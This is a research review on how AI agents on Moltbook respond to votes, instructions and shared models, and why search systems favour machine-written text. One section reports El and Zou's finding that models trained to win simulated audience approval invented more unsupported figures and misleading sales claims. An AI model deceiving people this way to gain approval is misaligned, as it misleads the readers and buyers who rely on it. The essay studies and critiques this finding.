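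Memory also complicates the comparison with Reddit. People who ignore a reply there have usually chosen to, but an agent that saves nothing between visits may leave a reply unanswered because it has no record of writing the post. Low reciprocity among such agents could reflect how their owners set them up more than any tendency of language models.

Agents can also influence one another without conversing. On the wiki, an agent that had reached the fourth question of a test would write down the questions so far and its answers, and an agent still on the second could prepare from those notes without replying. On Moltbook, an agent that reads a post and acts on it elsewhere leaves no comment or link, so none of these studies can count that influence.

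## Whether popularity changes what agents write

Agents on Moltbook seem to write much the same things whether or not their posts get votes. Developers can change this by training a model on what an audience prefers. In most experiments, the trained model also made more unsupported claims.

On human platforms, votes influence both readers and authors. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. Authors see their scores too, and many repeat what people liked and drop what people ignored.

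A vote can affect an agent's writing in two ways. It can appear in the agent's context window, for instance as a score next to one of its earlier posts, and influence the next post without changing the model. An operator can also train the model on high-scoring posts, which changes how it writes in every later session, even when its context contains no scores.

Votes can influence what an agent writes through its context only if the agent looks up its scores and still has the posts in view when it writes. Many agents probably don't. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes a checklist that has Moltbook agents fetch the 25 newest posts, find three that interest them, comment, upvote what they like, and follow authors they have upvoted several times. None of these steps fetches the scores of the agent's own posts. The feed is also sorted by age, so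 votes don't affect which posts the agent reads.

### What agents did after receiving votes

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents respond to votes, using 290,251 posts from Moltbook's launch to 8 February. Like Ayan, they converted texts into numbers representing their meaning, then used these to measure how much posts differed.

They divided each agent's posts, in order, into blocks of ten. In each block they picked out the three posts with the highest scores (upvotes minus downvotes) and the three with the lowest. An agent that learns from votes should write its next ten posts closer to the top three and further from the bottom three. They measured this as

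net progress = change in distance to the bottom three − change in distance to the top three,

where each change runs from the average of the current block to the average of the next. Suppose an agent starts at a distance of 0.20 from both groups. If its next block is 0.25 from the bottom three and 0.15 from the top three, its net progress is 0.05 − (−0.05) = 0.10.

Li and colleagues then shuffled the scores within each block and repeated the calculation to see what net progress would look like if votes had no influence. The real and shuffled results both centred near zero and overlapped almost completely. The same happened when they compared wording instead of meaning.

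Comments had no more effect than votes. After an agent commented on a post, its next 20 posts were on average no closer in meaning to that post than its previous 20 had been, and the result was about the same for random posts from the same day. The site as a whole did not converge either. The average meaning of a day's posts soon stabilized, but individual posts stayed as different from one another as before. Among agents with at least ten posts, the second half of their posts was no closer to the site's average than the first half, and the most active agents changed least.

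No lasting leaders emerged on Moltbook, since the accounts at the centre of its comment network changed from day to day. The researchers published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and one received valid recommendations. This is weak evidence that agents have no shared favourites, because many ordinary posts there also go unanswered.

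The vote test has the right design, but it covers few agents and only twelve days. An agent needs at least 20 posts to supply two blocks, while the average author in the data had written between seven and eight. Many posts also have the same score. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' larger collection, 53.9% had no upvotes. If seven of an agent's ten posts have a score of zero, the "bottom three" are chosen arbitrarily from those seven, which would hide a small effect. The result rules out a strong, quick response among prolific agents, but not a weak or slow one.

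Even an agent that studied its scores might have learned little from them. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.063 between a post's word count and its upvotes, so length accounts for about 0.4% of the variation in upvotes. Including a link mattered even less. They didn't measure how good the posts were, so votes may have depended on some quality that length and links don't capture.

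### Drift after a popular post

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *MoltNet*, concluding from Moltbook data collected in early 2026 that agents respond strongly to social rewards. They selected 9,214 agents that had a substantial profile description and at least three posts, one of them with a positive score. For each agent, they compared the profile description with the posts written before and after its most upvoted post.

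Feng and colleagues report that after their most upvoted post, 71.0% of agents wrote posts that were less similar to their descriptions. The average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Agents whose top post had more votes were more likely to drift from their descriptions. Agents, especially popular ones, also posted more after their most upvoted post.

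Both findings can be true, because an agent can drift away from its description without moving towards whatever earned it votes. For example, an agent that describes itself as a gardening assistant might get its most upvotes for a joke about tomatoes and then write about software. It would have drifted after a reward by Feng and colleagues' measure, but ignored its feedback by Li and colleagues' measure.

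The comparison also doesn't show that votes caused the drift, because it has no baseline such as shuffled scores. Among agents active for at least five days in a row, the running average of similarity between their output and their descriptions fell from 0.526 on the first day to 0.484 on the fifth. If those agents wrote equal amounts each day, their output on the fifth day alone averaged about 0.47. An agent that introduces itself in its first post and then moves on to other subjects would show this decline even if it received no votes.

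Token claims are another likely cause. They made up more than half of the posts in the *MoltNet* data, and Feng and colleagues don't mention excluding them from this analysis. If an agent wrote about its subject, collected some votes and then joined the token scheme, it would seem to have stopped following its description because of the votes. Li and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they removed posts repeated more than 1,000 times and their data end on 8 February, the day before token claims flooded the site.

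The test with shuffled scores is better evidence on whether votes steer content. The link between more votes and more drift is the strongest evidence that they do, but agents with very popular posts may differ in other ways, such as having joined earlier. Repeating the *MoltNet* analysis without token claims, and with a randomly chosen post in place of the most upvoted one, would show how much of the drift is related to popularity.

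### When the prompt includes popularity counts

Agents react to social information when software shows it to them. In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) simulated a day on a platform like Weibo, the Chinese microblogging service. They built 558 agents from the profiles of real users, ran them on a small Qwen model, and started with 50 real posts about the AI developer DeepSeek. Whenever an agent became active, it saw a set of posts with current like and share counts, and could read, like or repost them, or quote them with its own comment.

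The researchers varied the information load, showing an agent about 7, 10, 18 or 33 posts at a time. They also varied the norm in the prompt, a statement of what users typically do. One version said about 80% of responses were likes, another described reposting as the default, and a third contained no norm. Popularity counts built up as the agents acted, and the researchers did not set them.

Agents read without responding in 73 to 98% of cases, depending on the condition. The more posts an agent saw, the less likely each one was to get a response. With no norm in the prompt and a popularity score of zero, the fitted chance of a post getting a response fell from about 6% when an agent saw 7 posts to under 2% when it saw 33. Reposts made up less than 2% of responses without a norm, but 62 to 83% when the prompt described reposting as typical.

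Popularity had the strongest association with whether agents responded. In the least crowded condition without a norm, a one-unit rise in the logarithmic popularity score raised the fitted chance of a response from about 6% to 86%. When the prompt favoured reposting, popularity mattered even more in crowded feeds.

The effects of load and norms are causal, because the researchers set both. The popularity figure may not reflect a causal effect, because all the agents ran on the same model, and a post that appealed to one would probably appeal to the others even with its counts hidden. The analysis doesn't adjust for the posts' content. A test that assigned false counts at random would separate the effect of popularity from the effect of content. Peng and colleagues measured which button an agent pressed, but they didn't measure whether popularity changed what it wrote.

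Zerhoudi and colleagues found that Moltbook's agents ignored general advice to upvote good posts until it became an explicit step in their checklist. This suggests that an operator could also get agents to use their past scores when writing, by adding a checklist line such as "look up the scores of your last ten posts and write more like the best ones". None of these studies tried such a line, and it would help only if there were something to learn from the scores.

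### Training a model on approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested the training route. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They prompted the models to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

For each source, a model wrote two drafts. An audience of 20 simulated people, all played by the model GPT-4o mini with different personal descriptions, explained their reactions and chose the draft they preferred. El and Zou then trained the writing model in one of two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the draft that most of the audience chose, discarded the other, and minimised

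loss = −log P(preferred draft | source),

which makes similar drafts more likely in future. In the other method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's explanations. Neither method contains a term for accuracy, so an invented detail that wins votes gets reinforced like any other winning feature.

Afterwards, the trained and untrained models competed on 1,024 new sources per task, and GPT-4o checked their texts for misleading sales claims or for figures missing from the source. These are the results for text feedback:

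| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained model | Texts flagged before training | Texts flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In the study's best-known result, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This result is for Qwen's social media posts, where the share of posts flagged as disinformation rose by about three percentage points from a very low base. The abstract's figures for sales and elections are less useful, because they combine gains from one training run with harms from another.

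"Disinformation" here means any number or quantitative claim that isn't in the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80. This check misses lies that contain no numbers and can flag true figures.

Models sometimes gained approval without inventing more figures. Llama's social media posts, for example, became more popular while containing fewer invented figures. El and Zou also repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models again gained approval, but invented figures didn't increase on average in campaign speeches, and they fell in three of four runs on social media. Populist phrases and misleading sales claims increased in every run with both audiences, though half of the increases in misleading sales claims were smaller than the variation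 between repeated checks.

The study also lacks a control model trained on randomly chosen drafts. Without one, it is unclear how much of the change came from the audience's preferences and how much from further training on the model's own output.

A more basic limit is that the simulated audience only chose between two texts. Real customers can return a "silicone" phone case that turns out to be plastic, and real readers can look up a death toll. El and Zou also tested sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to its win rate in simulation. The appeal therefore carries over to people, but these participants couldn't examine the products either, so the test doesn't show whether deception would still benefit sellers once buyers found out.

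This objection is weaker on a platform where the readers are agents, because a simulated audience then resembles the real one. El and Zou make the same point about future markets in which one model sells to another.

### How an unresponsive network could become responsive

The lack of response to popularity on Moltbook may depend on how operators run their agents now, and they could change that with little computing. One of El and Zou's training runs took one to two hours on a single graphics processor. An operator could download posts and scores from Moltbook, train an open model on the most successful posts, and run existing agents on the result. The agents would then write for approval without remembering earlier sessions or seeing a score, and every agent on that model would change at once.

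What agents learned would depend on what their operator rewarded. A model might learn very little from upvotes on Moltbook, which are only loosely related to the measured features of posts, but it would learn more from comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that posts containing a question attracted comments 1.8 times as often and posts with emojis 1.6 times as often, and longer posts also did better. A model trained to get comments would therefore probably write longer posts with more questions. But the best predictor of comments was the author's existing reputation score, which better writing can't raise quickly. Operators probably have a stronger incentive to train on engagement where approval brings in money or votes, as in El and Zou's sales and election tasks.

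## Whether search and selection systems favour machine-written text

Many search and selection systems favour machine-written text, but some do not, and the difference depends largely on how developers trained them. On Moltbook, votes and timers largely determine what agents read. On the open web, an agent mostly reads what search systems return, and these systems rank pages at least partly by their wording.

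### How a page reaches an answer

A search system first narrows millions of pages down to a few hundred candidates. The older way to do this is to look for shared words. The most common formula, BM25, adds up a score for each word *w* in the query:

score = Σ IDF(*w*) × (*k* + 1) × *tf* / (*k* × (1 − *b* + *b* × length / average length) + *tf*).

Here *tf* is the number of times the word occurs on the page, IDF is a weight that is higher for rarer words, and *k* and *b* are constants. If *k* is 1.2 and the page has average length, a word adds 1.0 times its IDF to the page's score if it occurs once, 1.57 times if it occurs three times, and never more than 2.2 times. Repeating one keyword therefore helps a page much less than including more of the query's words.

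The newer method, dense retrieval, uses a neural network to convert the query and each page into vectors, or lists of numbers, and scores the page by the inner product of the two. This can match "fix a flat" with a page about punctured tyres. Developers usually train the network on queries paired with passages that people marked as relevant, adjusting it until those passages score higher than others. The standard training set is MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages.

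A slower program, the re-ranker, then compares the query with each leading candidate and sorts them again. Finally, a language model receives the top few pages and either writes an answer that cites some of them or chooses one product to buy. A preference for machine-written text can arise at any of these steps.

### Source bias and how retrievers are trained

Dai, Zhou and colleagues first described source bias in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2023). They had language models rewrite scientific abstracts and Wikipedia passages without changing the meaning, mixed the new versions with the originals, and ran ordinary queries. Human judges found the two versions equally relevant in at least 98% of cases, but dense retrievers tended to rank the machine version higher, and re-rankers showed the same tendency more strongly.

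One explanation is that machine-written text tends to have lower perplexity, meaning that it is more predictable to a language model. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Perplexity Trap* that retrievers built on language models overrate low-perplexity text. If they are right, building a retriever on a language model would introduce the bias.

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, dispute that the bias is inherent. They noticed that the dense retrievers in the original study had all gone through training on MS MARCO, so they tested retrievers before and after such training. These are their results for one retriever, Contriever, on questions about Wikipedia. The percentages are the share of questions for which each version of the correct passage came first:

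| Training on labelled pairs | Human version first | Machine version first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| Wikipedia questions with human passages | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| Wikipedia questions with machine-rewritten passages | 22.1% | 36.7% |

The same network can thus favour either kind of text, depending on its training data. The evidence that MS MARCO in particular causes the bias is more mixed than Xion and Nejdl suggest. They trained or tested four retrievers on two datasets. After MS MARCO training, seven of the eight combinations of retriever and dataset favoured machine text for first place, but only five had moved in that direction. The other three had strongly favoured machine text beforehand, and training weakened or reversed the preference. After training, two of the retrievers also put a correct passage first for under 10% of queries on the scientific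 abstracts, down from over 45%.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, which covers 13 retrievers and 14 datasets. The five retrievers whose training relied on relevance labels each favoured machine text on all 14 datasets, though not always by a statistically significant margin. The other eight had mixed preferences. The bias was moderate. On the five datasets reported in most detail, machine versions made up half of the pool and took roughly 55 to 58% of the top five places on average, with higher places counting for more.

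Retrievers may learn to favour machine-written text from the relevance labels they are trained on. In the MS MARCO dataset, passages that people marked as relevant are more predictable than the rest and use slightly more specific words. Machine text differs from human text in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to separate relevant passages from the rest can also learn to score machine-like style more highly.

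To test this, the researchers trained retrievers using only passages relevant to other queries as the wrong answers, so style gave little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. The average gap between the machine and human shares of the top five results fell from 9.7 to 2.3 percentage points, but search became less accurate. They also tried to reduce the bias without retraining, by measuring the average difference between the vectors of machine and human versions and removing that component from every page's vector. Between 10% and 67% of the bias remained, depending on the retriever.

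Predictability alone explains little of the bias. Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with each retriever's own network and found that the more predictable version scored higher only about half the time. Huang, Bi and colleagues found that the correlation between perplexity and score was no stronger than 0.033, which accounts for about 0.1% of the variation. They call relevance labels a plausible contributor to the bias rather than its only cause, because changing the wrong answers used in training also changes how hard the training task is.

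BM25 has no training of this kind, and whether it favours human or machine-written text depends on who wrote the query. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewrote the documents of eight collections with one model and the queries with another. With human queries, BM25 favoured human documents in all eight collections. With machine-written queries, this preference weakened in all eight and disappeared or slightly reversed in about half.

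Researchers have shown that word-matching formulas give higher scores to documents whose words are distributed like the query's. Models tend to write "significant" and "typically" where people write "important" and "mostly", so a model's query shares more words with a model's page. As agents take over searching from people, even a formula with no bias of its own will therefore increasingly favour machine-written pages.

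### Which description a model chooses

At the last step, a model picks from a short list. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether models at this step favour items that a model has described. They collected human descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models write alternatives. For products, the models worked from features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description; for papers, from the full text without the abstract; and for films, from only the title and year.

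The same five models then chose which of two products to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy. Both options were really the same item, once with its human description and once with a machine description, and the researchers showed each pair in both orders. Research assistants made the same choices without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often each group chose the machine description:

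| Item | Writer | Chosen by people | Chosen by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

Laurito and colleagues measure bias as how much more often models choose machine-written text than people do. By this measure, the bias is large for products, moderate for papers, and absent for films when GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions. The figures for people are rough because only 13 human assistants took part, six for each type of item.

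Many models also tend to pick the option in a particular position, whether first or second. Showing each pair in both orders keeps this bias from favouring human or machine text, but it pulls the results towards 50%. If position alone determines 40% of a model's choices and the model picks machine text in 90% of the rest, it will pick machine text only 74% of the time overall.

In a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) objected that the models were not told who had written each text. They may be responding to a style that models happen to share rather than discriminating against people as a group. Yu also suggested that some human descriptions may have been worse, and that a preference for clear, efficient writing is not necessarily a prejudice.

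Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Yu et al* that professionals typically write product descriptions and abstracts, and that the human comparison was included to detect differences in quality. They accepted that style might explain the result, through a "halo effect" in which a familiar style makes the item seem better. They still considered this an error, because the style of a description is no evidence that a product is good.

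The reply is convincing for products, where people mostly preferred the human text. It is weaker for films, because a model given only a title and year may describe different events from those in the human summary.

Experiments with labels support Yu's point about identity. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) reports that models judging creative writing favour text labelled as human-written, and do so more strongly than people. Models can therefore prefer machine style while marking down text they are told a machine wrote. If machine-written pages were labelled, as some propose, the label could offset some of the advantage their style gives them.

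### A shared taste

If each model favoured only its own writing, the advantage of machine text would depend on which model happened to be choosing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this with the original data from Laurito and colleagues, 21,828 valid choices. For each type of item, he arranged the results in a grid of five writers by five choosers and fitted

share = average + writer effect + chooser effect + γ (only where writer and chooser are the same model).

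The writer effect measures how attractive a model's text is to all choosers, and the chooser effect measures how strongly a model favours machine text in general. The remaining term, γ, is the premium for a model's own text. In a complete grid, it equals the average of the five own-text cells minus the average of the other twenty. For products, these averages were 78.8% and 77.5%, so the premium was 1.3 percentage points.

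The premium across all three types of item was 1.9 points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), which is not distinguishable from zero. The test had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of five points but could easily have missed one of two or three points. By contrast, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time.

The result is relevant to Żatuchin's company, which measures how AI systems describe brands, but anyone can recompute it from the public data. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Other studies he cites did find that models grading answers favour those from models of the same family by 3 to 12 points, so models may favour related models in other tasks.

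When most participants are agents, a stylistic preference shared across models has more serious consequences than each model's preference for its own output would. A publisher can appeal to agents running on many different models by writing in one style, and adding more kinds of model won't cancel the bias.

### From a preference to a share of the results

Even a modest preference can change what readers see. If machine-written pages make up a share *p* of the pool and each is *r* times as likely to be chosen as a human page, their share of the places is

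*r* × *p* / (*r* × *p* + 1 − *p*).

If half the pool is synthetic and *r* is 1.5, synthetic pages get 0.75 / 1.25, or 60%, of the places.

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, measured such shares in an experiment. For each of 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, they collected ten pages through Google's search service. They then had the small model GPT-5 nano act as a search-optimisation specialist and write 20 new pages per question, combining material from the ten originals and including distinctive keywords from them. They added one synthetic page per question in each of 20 rounds. After each round, either BM25 or GPT-5 nano ranked the pages, and GPT-5 nano answered the question from the top ten.

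| Synthetic share of pool | Of top ten (BM25 / model) | Of cited pages (BM25 / model) | Correct answers (BM25 / model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 68.2% / 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% / 45.1% | 56.1% / 52.7% | 69.5% / 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% / 76.0% | 76.8% / 78.5% | 69.1% / 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% / 80.0% | 87.0% / 81.7% | 67.7% / 70.2% |

When half the pool was synthetic, a synthetic page was about 2.1 times as likely as an original to reach the top ten with BM25, and about 3.2 times as likely with the model ranker. The effect looks milder in the first row with synthetic pages only because there were five of them for ten places, so their share could not exceed 50%. The answering model added to the effect. With the same half-synthetic pool and BM25 ranking, it was about 1.6 times as likely to cite a synthetic page from the top ten as an original one.

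These ratios reflect more than source bias. A model judge found the correct answer in 66.8% of the synthetic pages but only 51.7% of the originals, and the synthetic pages contained keywords chosen to raise their ranking. A ranker that scored pages only on correctness and relevance would also have favoured the synthetic pages.

Yu and colleagues call it "retrieval collapse" when synthetic pages first crowd out other sources and then let bad content in. The first stage did not reduce measured accuracy, but the answers relied on fewer independent sources. All 20 synthetic pages for a question drew on the same ten originals, so an agent that finds a claim on eight of those pages may have found one source copied eight times.

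A separate test examined the second stage. This time a model wrote clickbait articles without using the originals, then replaced facts with plausible errors. Even when these pages made up 67% of the pool, they filled only 19% of BM25's top ten and at most 0.1% of the model ranker's. The answering model almost never cited them.

With BM25, the share of correct answers fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. Yu and colleagues attribute this drop to the adversarial pages, but accuracy with the model ranker changed by a similar amount between rounds even though almost none of those pages got past it. The test also shows that rankers don't favour a page just because a machine wrote it, since the well-researched machine-written pages ranked above the originals and the careless ones ranked below them.

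### When the advantage compounds

A 1.5 to 1 preference for synthetic text does not by itself make the synthetic share of search results grow. If the pool stays half synthetic, synthetic text keeps 60% of the places in the results, however many searches people and agents run.

The advantage compounds only if selection affects what people and agents publish next. Human writers might stop publishing when they lose readers, or agents might base new pages on the ones they found. If each new pool had the same make-up as the previous round's results, the synthetic share would rise from 50% to 60%, 69%, 77% and then 84% over four rounds. New pages also have to replace or outnumber old ones. If only a tenth of the pool were replaced each round, the share would reach 54% after four rounds.

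The preference for machine-written text must also last as the pool of pages changes. It could become stronger, since Xion and Nejdl's results suggest that retrievers trained on machine-written pages favour them more. But developers could weaken it with the corrections that Huang, Bi and colleagues tested.

Yu and colleagues' experiment leaves out the crucial link between what rankers choose and what gets published, because the researchers added a synthetic page every round regardless of the rankers' choices. The machine-written share of new English articles has stayed near half since early 2025, so it shows no compounding so far. This doesn't rule out compounding, because search engines may be correcting for machine text, and most searches until now have come from people.

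## Accounts that act alike because they share instructions and models

Accounts that never communicate can still act together if something outside them affects them all, just as people in a street open their umbrellas when it starts to rain without looking at one another. On Moltbook, thousands of agents follow the same instruction files, wake at the same interval and often run on the same language models. The files influence what agents do, the schedule influences when they do it, and the models influence how they write and which mistakes they make.

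### One file, thousands of agents

Even an example in a file can steer a whole population. Every posting example in Moltbook's files names the community "general", and Zerhoudi and colleagues found 63.4% of all posts there. Token claims inflate that figure, but without them "general" would still hold about 38% of posts. (The paper gives 23%, because it subtracts the claims from "general" but not from the total.)

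To test whether changing the files changes behaviour, the researchers collected 41 old copies from the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. The copies date from 30 January to 5 March and show six changes. For each change, the researchers compared activity in the seven days before with activity in the seven days after, but they had only four days of data after the last change.

| Date | Change | Measured effect |
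|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | None visible |
| 5 February | A visit every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts with any comment: 90.1% → 32.0% |
| 8 February | Caps on agents in their first 24 hours | Actions on an agent's first day: 32.9 → 4.0 (−88%) |
| 14 February | Ban on promoting cryptocurrency in "general" | Crypto posts there per day: 24,055 → 4,167 (−83%) |
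| 25 February | Puzzle before a post becomes visible; looser rules on following | Posts per day: 12,176 → 31,629 (+160%) |
| About 1 March | Redesigned checklist | Posts per day: 33,868 → 17,616 (−48%) |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits work at once, while advice works only as a step in the checklist.

Every agent fetches the same files, so there is no control group, and anything else that happened in the same week looks like an effect of the change. The early windows also overlap. The week after 5 February includes the new caps of 8 February, and the weeks after both dates include the surge of token claims that began on 9 February.

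The caps probably explain only part of the 88% drop. New agents wrote almost as many posts on their first day as before (3.57, down from 3.78), which is still above the new limit of three. Nearly all of the drop was in other actions, mainly comments, which fell from about 29 per agent to 0.4. The cap allows twenty comments, so it could have lowered the average to 0.4 only if a tiny minority of agents had been writing almost all of them. More likely, a different kind of agent was joining. The number of newcomers rose from 24,478 in the week before to 68,629 in the week after, and many may have come to claim tokens, which requires posts but no comments.

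The cryptocurrency ban has a similar problem. Crypto posts in "general" fell by 83%, but their share of posts there only went from 40.5% to 35.7%. These figures imply that posts on other subjects fell by about 79%, so most of the drop came from a general decline in posting. The crypto share kept falling, to 15.1% in the week before 25 February, but rebounded to 53.1% the week after.

The number of posts rose by 160% at the same time. Most of the additional posts were probably invisible, since the share of posts still waiting for verification rose from 28.7% to 66.8%, while verified posts increased only 19%, from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day. The puzzle gave agents no obvious reason to post more, but some may have resubmitted posts that stayed hidden. Posts from the week before already had verified, pending and failed statuses, so Moltbook may have been testing agents before its file mentioned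 the puzzle.

The redesigned checklist is the change most directly linked to what followed it. It told agents not to post "just because it's been a while", and posting fell by almost half. But the archive first captured the new version on 5 March, so its exact start date is uncertain, and four days of data are too few to separate its effect from the site's general decline.

Other new steps in the same checklist changed little. The checklist made replying to comments on one's own posts the top priority, yet the share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. It also told agents to upvote whatever they enjoyed, but the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with upvotes fell slightly. These results are weak evidence that turning advice into a checklist step makes agents follow it. The line between hard limits and advice is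 also blurry, because the cryptocurrency ban was itself just a sentence in skill.md, not a step in the checklist.

Controlled tests on coding agents give better evidence that instruction files cause behaviour. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) compared old and revised versions of skill files in a sandbox and found that agents with the revised version more often took the action it required. *SkillJuror* (2026) tested the effect of layout by rearranging skills so that agents could open supporting files as needed. The average number of files and other resources an agent used per task rose from 1.18 to 3.85. Moltbook's files therefore very likely steer its agents, but the before-and-after percentages are poor estimates of how much.

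### Same interval, different moments

On 5 February, Moltbook changed the interval between agents' visits from four hours to 30 minutes. For 10,000 agents, that means 480,000 visits a day instead of 60,000. Each agent had eight times as many chances to post and to comment, so the ratio of comments to posts would have stayed the same if agents had done the same things at each visit as before.

The share of posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to the number of posts outgrowing the agents' capacity to comment. In their daily counts, comments peaked at 2.2 million in one day between 4 and 6 February, then dropped below 10,000 a day on 11 and 12 February, when agents were writing up to 148,897 posts a day. The agents' visiting schedule is an unlikely cause, because more frequent visits wouldn't explain a more than 200-fold drop in comments.

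Token claims, only 8.2% of which received a comment in Ayan's data, could account for the whole fall. If claims made up 70% of the posts in that week and the rest received comments as often as before, the overall share would be

0.70 × 8.2% + 0.30 × 90.1% = 32.8%.

First comments also arrived later after the change, with the median delay rising from 36.2 to 51.2 seconds among posts that received a comment. The paper's text says that agents responded faster, which contradicts its own figures.

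Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret delays this short as a sign that programs are constantly watching for new posts. Such programs may exist, but many agents that each visit infrequently could produce the same delays. If 10,000 agents each visit every four hours at unrelated times, one arrives every 1.4 seconds on average. A new post would get about 25 visits in its first 36 seconds.

This assumes that agents on the same schedule don't all wake at the same moment. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, tested this with data from 28 January to 4 February, when the interval was still four hours. The test places every action on a dial that takes four hours to go round, draws an arrow from the centre to each one, and averages the arrows:

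*r* = | Σⱼ exp(2πi *t*ⱼ / 4 hours) | / *n*,

where *t*ⱼ is the time of action *j* and *n* is the number of actions. If agents act evenly around the dial, *r* is 0, and if they all act at the same point, it is 1. Eziz found 0.0308. That is what one would see if 3% of the activity fell at a single point in the cycle and the other 97% was spread evenly. A search for regular cycles didn't find a strong four-hour rhythm either.

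The instruction's wording helps explain this, since in the version Willison quoted, each agent counts four hours from its own last visit, so agents that joined at different times stay out of step. *Autoreflection* (2026) lists other reasons an agent might act off schedule: another agent mentions it, it retries after hitting a rate limit, its owner's laptop shuts down, or the owner runs out of credit with the model's provider. An agent can also wake on time and post nothing. Eziz's data end the day before the interval changed, so they can't show whether agents now bunch on the hour and half-hour, when many schedulers fire by default.

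A shared schedule therefore need not produce waves of posts, but it determines how quickly a change of instructions spreads. Every agent fetches a new file within four hours if they visit every four hours, or within 30 minutes if they visit every half hour.

### Same prompt, similar answers

Nobody outside Moltbook knows which models its agents run on. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1.5% of agents name a model in their profile, and 89% of those name Anthropic's Claude. They think the models explain whatever stayed the same through all six file changes, including a flattering tone and near-identical self-descriptions. But these traits could also come from OpenClaw's default personality file, which begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Moltbook's changes didn't touch that file, so its influence would have persisted too.

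*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* separates the influence of instructions from that of models. The researchers ran thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week, all with the same checklist. Among five agents on the same Gemini model that differed only in their personality files, the average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 to 261 words. Among five agents that shared the default personality but ran on different models, it ranged from 92 to 216 words. The tersest agent was instructed in its personality file to speak rarely, so the wider range partly reflects agents following their instructions. With one agent per condition, some of the differences may also be due to chance. Still, an owner can apparently make an agent stand out by editing a single file, and agents with the default file differ in style if their models differ.

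Different models may still produce the same ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. Average similarity between pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models from Alibaba wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

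These scores are high partly because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Jiang and colleagues compared them with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score about 0.1. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead uses pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas. These pairs score about 0.7, and 20 to 32% of them exceed 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues treated as convergence. Same-request answers in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

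Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the original study's best-known example, metaphors about time. They found a river in 80.5% of answers from 15 newer models and in 90.2% of answers from 43 of the original models. Jiang and colleagues had also described a second cluster, time as a weaver, but weaving appears in only 3.3% of the answers from those 43 models. If a thousand agents on the newer models each wrote a metaphor about time, about 800 would mention a river, and they could easily seem to be copying one another.

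Neither study has a usable human comparison, so it is unknown whether people's answers would be more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. People might also choose the river often, since it is among the oldest human metaphors for time.

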